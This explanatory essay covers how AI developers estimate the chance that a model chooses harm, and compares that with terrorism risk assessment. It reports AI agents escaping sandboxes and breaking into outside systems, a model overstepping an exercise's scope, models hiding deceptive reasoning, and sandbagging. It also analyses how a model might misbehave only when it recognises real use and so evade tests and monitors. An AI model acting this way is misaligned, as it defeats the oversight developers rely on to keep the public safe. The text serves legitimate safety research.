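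## How do AI developers and researchers estimate the chance that a model will choose to do harm?

Developers mostly describe this chance in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in 2025 and "low" in August 2026. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, does harm only if it has the ability and uses it. Researchers therefore test capability, what a model can do when pushed to its limit, separately from propensity, how likely it is to choose a harmful action that it is able to take. Propensity corresponds to the attack probabilities in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

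### A failing part or an adversary?

A model can fail by accident, as a pump can. If it misremembers a file name and deletes the wrong folder, a backup copy solves the problem, whether or not the model knows the backup exists. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself, and excludes accidental failures, giving hallucination as an example.

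A model that can plan may look for a way round a safeguard. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to an internal service that managed software components, used it as a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and reached the internet through it. An event tree with one probability for agents communicating and another for agents getting online would have missed that a single weakness allowed both.

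A model can behave like this without being hostile. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured address system, probably just to complete the task. But a safeguard that fails only when something searches for its weak point has no fixed failure rate, whatever the motive for the search.

The comparison with terrorists also has limits. Unlike anyone studying a terrorist cell, a developer trains the model, can read much of what it writes, and can run it in the same situation thousands of times.

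### One small chance, two kinds of risk

"The chance that a model will choose to do harm" can mean two different things. Suppose a company gives a model a million tasks, and there are two possibilities for what the model is like:

- The model sabotages one task in 100,000, at random.
- There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that training has produced a model that sabotages one task in 100. Otherwise it never sabotages anything.

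The expected number of sabotaged tasks is ten in both cases. In the first case, the company will almost certainly see some sabotage and can learn from it. In the second, there is a 99.9% chance that it will see none and a 0.1% chance that it will see about 10,000 sabotaged tasks. The one-in-a-thousand chance expresses epistemic uncertainty about a single model's disposition, which every copy shares, so running more copies does not average out the risk. When developers write that misalignment is unlikely, they often mean this second kind of chance.

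### Anthropic's claims and phrases

In a pilot published in October 2025, mainly about the model Claude Opus 4, Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without anyone noticing. They did not think these general reasons were enough by themselves, so they also examined the most obvious routes to sabotage one at a time.

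The first reason is a judgement about the model's goals. It is used in the argument much as the intelligence analysts' judgements were used in Battelle's tree, except that Anthropic had tested its model. The second reason concerns what an opponent could achieve if it tried, which is close to what the National Research Council committee wanted from DHS.

Anthropic avoided calling the document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. That name might have implied that the company had shown the risk to be below a preset level, when it claimed only to describe the risk as it stood.

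Outsiders could check more of this than of the 2006 assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR and an internal review team at Anthropic both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk, but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

Anthropic organised its next case, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, as a series of claims. It used the same structure in its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) that February. Three of the claims concern propensity:

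- Anthropic had little reason to expect dangerous goals, given its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing coherently misaligned models on purpose.
- Tests before release found no such goals, and there was little risk that training had simply taught the model to pass the tests.
- The model could not have undermined the tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

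The third claim gets weaker as the models improve. METR reviewed a February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a March revision. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revision generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

The table shows how Anthropic's wording changed.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
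| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

The April rating shows a weakness of the scale. Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still described it with the same two words. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it judged tolerable at that level of capability but not for more capable models. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), recent cybersecurity incidents had led the company to drop the "very". Readers can tell that Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or went up a hundredfold. Sherman Kent had the same trouble with "a serious possibility".

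### A sum with words in it

The August 2026 report, at 186 pages, has the most explicit structure of any of these documents. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, tampering with the training data of future models, copying itself to outside computers, and quietly doing poor work on safety research. It then defined the risk as an expected harm and divided it by kind of misalignment. In outline:

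expected harm = sum over kinds of misalignment of (chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it)

This closely resembles the product formula for terrorism, with the existence of misalignment in place of threat and the failure of safeguards in place of vulnerability, but Anthropic used ratings for the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that safeguards fail |
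|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, present only in some situations | Low, rated together with harm | | Low |

Ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the kind of misalignment already observed certainly exists, has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and would cause $1 billion in harm if it did. Its expected harm is $50 million. Misalignment present only in some situations has a 2% chance of existing and a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and would cause $100 billion in harm, which adds $100 million. Misalignment present in most situations has a 0.1% chance of existing and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and would cause $1 trillion in harm, which adds $200 million.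 The total expected harm is $350 million.

If the 0.1% were 1%, the total would be $2.15 billion, six times as much. Many people would call both 0.1% and 1% "very low". So the overall rating could depend mostly on the judgement that is hardest to get direct evidence for.

Anthropic gave four arguments for that judgement. It had not seen severe misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned showed noticeable signs of it, though the company was less confident of this after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. It also thought its tests would still work on a model that could tell it was being tested.

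Anthropic argued for the probability step by step and did not simply ask a panel, so in one sense the probability is an output. But it does not meet the committee's standard for an output, which was that the attacker's choice should follow from the attacker's aims and options. Anthropic inferred the model's aims largely from not having caught it doing anything seriously harmful.

That inference depends on another claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If this is wrong, the clean record of earlier models and the test results are weaker evidence of safety, and the safeguards are also more likely to fail. Multiplying the factors as if they were independent would then understate the risk, because the same error affects all of them.

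The same problem affects the argument about safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that a model attempting harm would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and act. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being noticed and the attempts are independent, staff have a 97% chance of noticing at least one in ten. But if the model acts only when it has reason to think nobody is watching, ten attempts may be hardly easier to detect than one. Anthropic also acknowledged that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work, is hard to detect.

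In one part of the report, Anthropic considered the possibility that a person might deliberately make a model misaligned, rather than it happening by accident in training. It rated this risk low because such a person would have to get past its monitoring, and because few people would have a motive. The second reason is a defender's estimate of what human adversaries will choose to do, like the attack probabilities in the 2006 assessment.

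Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has begun to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers of the 2006 assessment did not have.

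### Google starts with capability

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats people's misuse of the model separately from loss of control over it. For misuse, it considers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. For loss of control, it sets out threat models and checks whether the model has reached "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which Google thinks a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. It then gives a broader assessment, listing the key assumptions, and goes on to assess the model's alignment, including whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.

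Developers who assess capability first may not need to estimate propensity. If a model cannot break out of a company's network, the developer need not know whether it would choose to. Once a model can do the harmful thing, the developer has to rely on evidence about its behaviour to argue that it is safe.

A developer can count how often a model cheats or oversteps its instructions in tests. Estimating the chance of a catastrophic choice from that count requires judgement, because a model that cheats on a coding exercise might or might not sabotage its developer.

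### OpenAI's answer depends on the stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different protections for three stages of a model's life: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's long account of the document includes figures for how quickly the company can stop a model, such as 35 seconds after an order, but none for how likely a model is to misbehave.

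OpenAI hardly needs such an estimate for its research. It holds that nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains its models in isolation from the internet and monitors what they do. Much like the designers of a nuclear plant's defences against a fixed threat, the company plans as though an attempt will happen and asks whether the defences would hold.

The question of propensity comes up again when employees start using the model outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI depends more on it behaving well. Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to act. It uses the results in a safety review to decide whether the model may move on. The chance of a harmful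 choice is therefore one consideration in a yes-or-no decision. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence about a model's alignment and discusses the limits of each. The sources are fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. One limit is that tests may not match real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real situations.

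OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, it would like these documents to be full safety cases, but it called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

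### Bringing PRA to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a method closer to the one engineers use for reactors. Assessors look for hazards by sampling systematically from the different aspects of an AI system, so that they don't consider only the dangers they already had in mind. They then trace pathways from the system to the harm, working forwards from causes and backwards from outcomes, and quantify the risk along them. They also use a set of tools to manage uncertainty, and they write down their reasoning, with a workbook to guide them through the process.

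Suppose an assessor knows that a model can edit a company's software. Working forwards, the model might insert a hidden flaw, a reviewer might miss it, and someone might later use it to steal customers' data. Working backwards from the theft, the assessor might also find a pathway in which an employee asks the model to insert the flaw. The two pathways share most of their steps, such as the reviewer missing the flaw, and the assessor can use tests to estimate the probabilities of those steps. For the first step of the employee's pathway, the assessor needs the probability that an employee will decide to commit a crime, and companies have some records of how often employees do. For the first step of the other pathway, the assessor needs the model's propensity to insert the flaw without being asked.

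An assessor who uses probabilistic risk assessment for a misaligned model has to assign a probability to a choice, as DHS did. Writing down the reasons for that probability makes it easier to challenge, and would have answered some of the complaints about the 2006 assessment, but the probability is still an input to the analysis. To make it an output, the assessor could replace it with a decision branch, as Parnell did, but would then have to specify the model's goals.

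Some proposals would have developers do much of their risk analysis before the final training run, when they can still change their plans easily. This makes it harder to estimate the chance that the model will choose to do harm, because the model does not exist yet and the only evidence about its propensity comes from earlier models.

### How small would the chance have to be?

A numerical risk threshold is the level above which risk is too high, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes a disaster. A developer can work backwards from the threshold, as with the break-even probability, instead of starting with an estimate of the model's propensity to attempt harm. Dividing the threshold by the chance that the safeguards would fail if the model attempted harm gives the highest propensity that would meet the threshold.

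| Chance that safeguards fail against an attempt | Highest acceptable chance of an attempt per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Any |

The bottom row is the extreme version of OpenAI's position on research, in which the safeguards are good enough that the model's propensity to do harm doesn't matter. The top row is closer to the position of a developer that gives a capable model wide access and trusts it to behave. Most real cases lie between the two, and in those the developer has to defend a specific small number for propensity, or at least an upper limit on it.

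The two columns also have to describe the same model. A developer might test its safeguards against a model that attacks clumsily, when the model that would really attempt harm has learned where the safeguards are weak. The true failure rate might then be 1 in 10 when the developer thinks it is 1 in 1,000, and the acceptable chance of an attempt would be a hundred times smaller than the developer believed.

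## Which of the arguments carry over to a misaligned AI model?

Whether an argument about terrorists applies to a misaligned AI model depends mainly on how the model fails. Some of the arguments require an adversary who reasons about the defender, while others require only facts the defender cannot see. Nobody appears to have applied the dispute between DHS and its critics to AI models in print, but AI researchers have reached several of the same conclusions through other arguments. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) comes closest, because it compares a model that misbehaves at a fixed rate with one that chooses when to misbehave.

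### Habit and strategy

A habitual failure happens at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. For example, a coding agent might misread its instructions and delete the wrong files in one task out of 500. Analysts can count such failures as they count pump failures. A strategic failure depends on what the model can detect about its situation, such as whether it is in a test or whether a person will read its work. Counting strategic failures in tests therefore measures only how the model behaves under test conditions.

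The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a count of this sort in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The 9 in 43 is an ordinary frequency, but it is poor evidence about what the model does in office work with its safeguards on.

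A developer could check whether such a rate reflects habit by running the same exercise with and without signs that somebody is monitoring it. If the model oversteps in 21% of runs either way, habit is a reasonable description. If it oversteps in 2% of runs when it sees signs of monitoring and in 21% when it doesn't, no single rate describes it. (The comparison fails if the model suspects that somebody is monitoring it anyway.)

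A model can fail strategically without a hostile long-term plan. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had obscured what they were doing. Such a model may have no goal beyond finishing the task, but hiding its actions is still a response to being watched.

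Outsiders find the two kinds of failure even harder to separate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for real incidents of AI scheming. It notes that when a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, it may be pursuing a different goal from the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The researchers told their classifier to assume a mundane error when it was uncertain. They expect this assumption to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at understanding complex tasks.

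Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its answers are scattered. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Bigger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent and sometimes less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

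This is the best evidence for treating AI failures as frequencies, but the models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026. The measure is also a share of all errors, so a model's few consistent errors could still be the most harmful. And a model that is trying to avoid detection may do best by misbehaving at random, so random behaviour does not rule out strategy.

The table lists the arguments in the same order as the rest of the comparison. "Inference" marks an application to AI that nobody appears to have published.

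| Argument about terrorists | Premise it needs | Does a misaligned model meet the premise? | Argued for AI in print? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices should be outputs | The adversary picks what best serves its aims | Only if it fails strategically | Yes |
| The adversary's aims are unknown | The defender cannot find out what it wants | Yes, more than terrorists do | Partly |
| The adversary knows things the assessor does not | It has information that changes its choice | Yes, if it can sometimes recognise real use | Yes |
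| Estimates can defeat themselves | The estimate affects the adversary | Yes, but mostly its successors | For text about AI in general; for risk estimates, inference |
| Pooled success rates mislead | Hidden groups have different rates | Yes, even if it fails by habit | Inference |
| Defences shift the adversary elsewhere | Something selects among the remaining options | Yes, and training can do the selecting | Partly |
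| The adversary is not a perfect optimiser | Its abilities are limited | Yes, but less so each year | Yes |
| Probabilities given a baseline are coherent | None about the adversary | Not needed | Inference |

### When the choice is an output

Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times. If the company never catches the assistant writing deliberately insecure code, it then uses the assistant 10,000 times. At the start, the company thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not.

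They first assume that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, at random. Its chance of passing every test is then about one in 23,000, so the company can be almost certain that an assistant that passes is aligned. This calculation fixes the probability of the assistant's choice in advance, as DHS did with terrorists.

They then let the assistant choose its own rate, *p*. It cannot tell tests from real use, it remembers nothing from one task to the next, and it cares only about how much insecure code it writes in real use. If *p* is high, the company will catch it in testing, and if *p* is zero, it achieves nothing. It therefore maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it then writes:

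(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*

The best rate is one in 1,001. The table compares this with the fixed rate and with an assistant that always knows when it is in a test.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance it passes all the tests | Chance that an assistant which passes is misaligned | Insecure programs in real use, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
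| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The committee's argument carries over to a model that fails strategically. If a company assumed the 1% rate but the assistant chose its own rate, the company would underestimate the chance of misalignment by a factor of about 6,000.

A developer can count habitual failures and does not need the game for them. The game is still useful, because one in 1,001 is also the fixed rate at which a habitual model does the most harm on average. At lower rates the model does less harm, and at higher rates it usually fails the tests. So if the tests match real use, a misaligned assistant of either kind causes at most 3.7 insecure programs on average, counting zero for the times it fails the tests, and the company does not need to know which kind it has.

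That limit no longer holds if the assistant can recognise tests or write flaws that the company does not notice. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating such results as facts about real models, since readers could wrongly conclude that enough tests would make the harm as small as they like.

### What does the model want?

The assistant's rate of misbehaviour is an output of this game, but its aims are an input that somebody had to choose, and the rate is extremely sensitive to them. Suppose the assistant also gets some value from each task on which it behaves well in real use, perhaps because it wants people to rely on it. If a well-behaved task is worth one two-thousandth as much to it as a harmful one, its best rate of misbehaviour falls by half, to about one in 2,000. If a well-behaved task is worth a thousandth as much, it never misbehaves at all. No test could measure a model's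 aims precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

DHS's objection that nobody could reduce a terrorist group's aims to a single quantity applies even more strongly to a misaligned AI model. Al-Qaeda's published statements, training manual and earlier attacks gave evidence of its aims. The National Research Council committee could reasonably assume, in the seventh chapter of its report, "a rough symmetry" in which the attacker wants to maximise what the defender wants to minimise. A misaligned model may do harm without aiming to kill anyone, while pursuing a high score, more computing time or something its developer has never thought of.

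The committee's reply, that an attacker with other aims does less of the harm that matters to the defender, also carries over. In the coding example, no change to the assistant's aims can push the average above 3.7 insecure programs, because the assistant that causes 3.7 already wants what the company fears most. This limit covers only insecure code, so the company would have to work out a separate limit for an assistant that spent its real tasks copying itself to other computers.

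Unknown aims are also a problem for experts who estimate attack probabilities directly. An expert on terrorism can at least look at what people in similar groups have done. For a new AI model, the nearest equivalent is how earlier models behaved, but their developers may have trained them differently.

### Signs that only the model can see

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can find out whether plan B would work, but the defender cannot. For a model, the most useful private information is whether it is being tested, and models often have some idea. UK AISI found that models could, when prompted, reliably tell alignment tests from harmless real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

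The effect depends on whether the signs appear in tests or in real use. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a model that usually has no evidence about whether it is being tested but occasionally finds a "smoking gun", something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. Suppose one real task in 100 contains proof that it is real, and no test contains such proof. The coding assistant's best strategy is to behave well until it sees that proof. With this strategy, it passes every test and writes about 100 insecure programs in 10,000 uses, compared with an average of 3.7 if it could not recognise real use. The company learns nothing from its tests, however many it runs.

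Suppose instead that most tests contain a give-away and real tasks never contain proof that they are real. When the assistant sees no give-away, it infers that it is probably in real use and misbehaves. The company then catches it whenever a test contains no give-away, so more tests help. A company that does not know which signs its model can recognise cannot tell whether more testing is worthwhile, just as the defender who did not know what the attacker could test could not tell which plan to expect.

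The argument from private information also applies to AI models that act strategically, and Kovařík and colleagues make it without referring to terrorism. The developer has one advantage over DHS, since it decides what the model sees. It can build tests from records of real work, or remove identifying details from real tasks.

In another respect, the developer is worse off than an intelligence service, which may have sources that do not depend on the terrorist group's cooperation, such as informants, intercepted messages or defectors. Almost everything a developer knows about a model's plans comes from the model's own outputs and internal workings, and often another model does the reading.

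An AI developer has far more to read than a terrorism analyst does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search through about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In all four, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the set of transcripts containing one of the four.

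No terrorism analyst has ever had such a complete record of what an adversary did. But the scan is better evidence about a model's habits than about its strategy, because it looked for obvious traces. A model that broke in openly because it believed it was in a simulation would leave those traces, whereas one that was trying to hide might not. The scan is also weaker evidence about strategy because the reviewer was another version of Claude.

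### Assessments in the training data

In Brown and Cox's argument, the attacker has to obtain the defender's ranking and decide to use it. A model can learn the contents of an assessment in training without looking for it, because developers train models on a large part of the internet.

Experiments provide evidence that training text about AI changes how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They wrote synthetic training documents about AI systems in many of these scenarios, but held some scenarios back to see whether the effects would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

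| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of misaligned AI made the models somewhat more misaligned, but only in the scenarios the stories covered, while stories of aligned AI made them much less misaligned in all scenarios. Most of the gap between the models trained on aligned stories and those trained on ordinary text remained after later training. However, the models trained on extra stories of misaligned AI ended up less misaligned after the later training than those trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour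 easier to train away.

These documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction, and the models answered multiple-choice questions, so any similar effect from published risk assessments is an inference. If there is one, the estimates are more likely to be self-fulfilling than self-defeating, because the models tended to behave as the text described. A risk report that sets out eight ways for a misaligned model to do harm also describes misaligned AI in detail.

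The effect is also delayed. A report on a finished model cannot change that model's weights, so it does not make its own estimate false. It may change the next model, which the developer has to assess separately anyway. In this respect, a self-referring estimate is less of a problem for AI than for terrorism, where the people who read the ranking may also carry out the attack.

A model that can search the internet could still read the report while it works, which is closer to what Brown and Cox had in mind. Anthropic's August 2026 report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including a section on the monitoring's limitations. A strategic model could learn from that section where to act, though a model that fails by habit would have no use for it. Anthropic can redact such passages or leave the report out of its training data, whereas DHS could not take a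 document back from a terrorist who had read it. But filtering is imprecise. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their main training data.

### Mixed rates and blocked routes

The argument about pooled success rates holds even without a clever adversary. Brown and Cox's defender went wrong because the data combined elite and ordinary attackers. A developer can make the same mistake by combining different kinds of tasks in one success rate.

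For example, a company might record 100 cases of a model overstepping its instructions in 100,000 test tasks, a rate of 0.1%. Suppose 99,000 of the tasks were routine and produced 10 of the cases, a rate of about 0.01%, while 1,000 were impossible to finish within the rules and produced the other 90, a rate of 9%. If one task in ten is impossible within the rules in real use, the model will overstep in about 0.9% of all tasks, nine times the rate in the tests, even though it behaves the same way on each kind of task. Since Anthropic saw misaligned actions mainly when tasks were difficult, this kind of mixture is quite likely.

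The remedy is to find the groups and measure each one, which developers can do more easily than DHS could. But they can't be sure they have found them all. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes adequate coverage an explicit assumption. For good behaviour in "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to misbehave, to count as evidence of alignment, the honeypots must be varied and representative of real use. The developer must also be able to rule out any strong process in real use that selects for the situations that trigger bad behaviour. Users who enjoy provoking a model select for those situations, and they can make bad behaviour that is very rare on average happen often, just as an attacker can wait for the day when the gate is open.

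Defences can also push a model towards other options. This requires only persistence, because a model may look for another way to finish a task when a safeguard blocks the first. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they used a service for managing software components as a message board.

Training can cause the same shift even when the model is not trying to get round anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The checks removed organisms that replicated quickly in those episodes, so the population evolved to replicate quickly in all the others, without any organism planning it. Kovařík and colleagues also report that when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and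 kept the behaviour.

So the argument about displacement also applies to models that fail by habit, a case it did not need to cover in the terrorism debate. Before using a training method to stop a bad behaviour, a developer has to ask what behaviour the method would reward instead.

### An adversary that the defender made

DHS could not change al-Qaeda's aims, and all three of the committee's models treat the attacker's aims as fixed. A developer can change the AI model itself, including its aims, which may be the most valuable difference between the two cases. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding about 1% more training text cut misaligned choices by four fifths.

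But the developer then has a new model, and the old failure counts may not apply to it. If the old model was failing strategically, the developer may also find it hard to tell whether the new model has different aims or has learned to pass the tests.

Because all copies of a model share the same weights, a developer that catches one copy hiding a flaw has evidence about every copy and can withdraw or retrain them all, whereas police who catch one terrorist cell may learn little about the others. Developers can also improve on the committee's idea of red teaming by having a copy of the adversary itself attack their defences. Such an attack shows what the model can do, as long as the copy tries its best.

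Shared weights are a disadvantage when copies check one another's work. Suppose an honest model misses a planted flaw 5% of the time, and a company uses two copies as reviewers. If their mistakes were independent, a flaw would get past both only 0.25% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance that training has produced a model that deliberately lets such flaws through, both copies would do so, and the overall chance rises to about 1.25%. Adding a third and a fourth copy would lower it only to about 1%, because they would let the flaw through too.

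Using models from another company as reviewers helps, but less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one large set of tests, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance when there are three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may therefore overstate the models' diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave. Both papers are about mistakes, and shared mistakes do not show that models from different companies would share a hidden aim.

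Evidence about safety can be correlated in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents write the research that a developer uses to decide whether the next model is safe. The agents would share weights, training data and the biases of the system that rewarded them. If ten papers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten relied on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 5%. DHS had a milder version of this problem when it compared two analyses that may have used the same experts' judgements.

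### How long will the model's limits last?

Defenders of PRA doubted that terrorists could work out the most damaging attack. The inconsistent errors reported by Hägele and colleagues suggest that AI models in 2026 have a similar limitation. Anthropic relied on a related point in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the company's report, explains that a model misaligned only in some situations would have to get a great many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

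This is a good argument, but it won't hold for long, because a moderate improvement at each step can make the whole plan at least a hundred times as likely to work. If a catastrophe requires ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of success at each, it succeeds at all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and at 90%, about once in three.

Terrorist groups also learn, but they don't usually become much better at planning between one assessment and the next. DHS was due to repeat its bioterrorism assessment every two years, while an AI developer may train a much stronger model within months. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, even a recent trend would be a poor guide.

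A model also doesn't have to reason well to behave like a good strategist. Kovařík and colleagues argue that a system only has to act *as if* it were strategic, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Engineers designed that behaviour, but selection produced something similar in the digital organisms, and selection during training could do the same in a model.

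### Conditional probabilities

Ezell and colleagues' claim that conditional probabilities are coherent is about the person making the judgement, so it applies unchanged to AI models. The hard part with terrorists was reassessing the probabilities after every change to the defences.

For habitual failures, the argument works better for AI than it did for terrorism. When a developer adds a safeguard, it can run the model on the same thousand tasks again and count the failures. The baseline is exact, because the developer knows which model it tested and with what instructions and safeguards. To measure the effect of a new safeguard, DHS would have had to interview its experts again, and would still have had only their opinions.

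For strategic failures, the developer needs the probability that the model will do harm given that it believes nobody will find out. That probability is coherent, and an expert could state it. But leaving the model alone does not ensure that it believes nobody will find out, because it might suspect a test, and it might not answer truthfully if asked. The developer has to convince the model that nobody is watching while still monitoring it, or infer the model's beliefs from its internal workings.

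## How low a probability can tests of an AI model support?

A developer can run a model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which is the best reason to think that the risk from a misaligned model is easier to estimate than the risk from terrorists. But if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, most of those trials may provide no evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

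### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a developer sees no misbehaviour, the usual upper limit on *p* is the value that would have made such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* must be about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

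If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the trials it fails to recognise provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. The table shows the limit after 10,000 clean trials.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Trials that count | Upper limit on misbehaviour when it sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 26% |
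| All | 0 | None |

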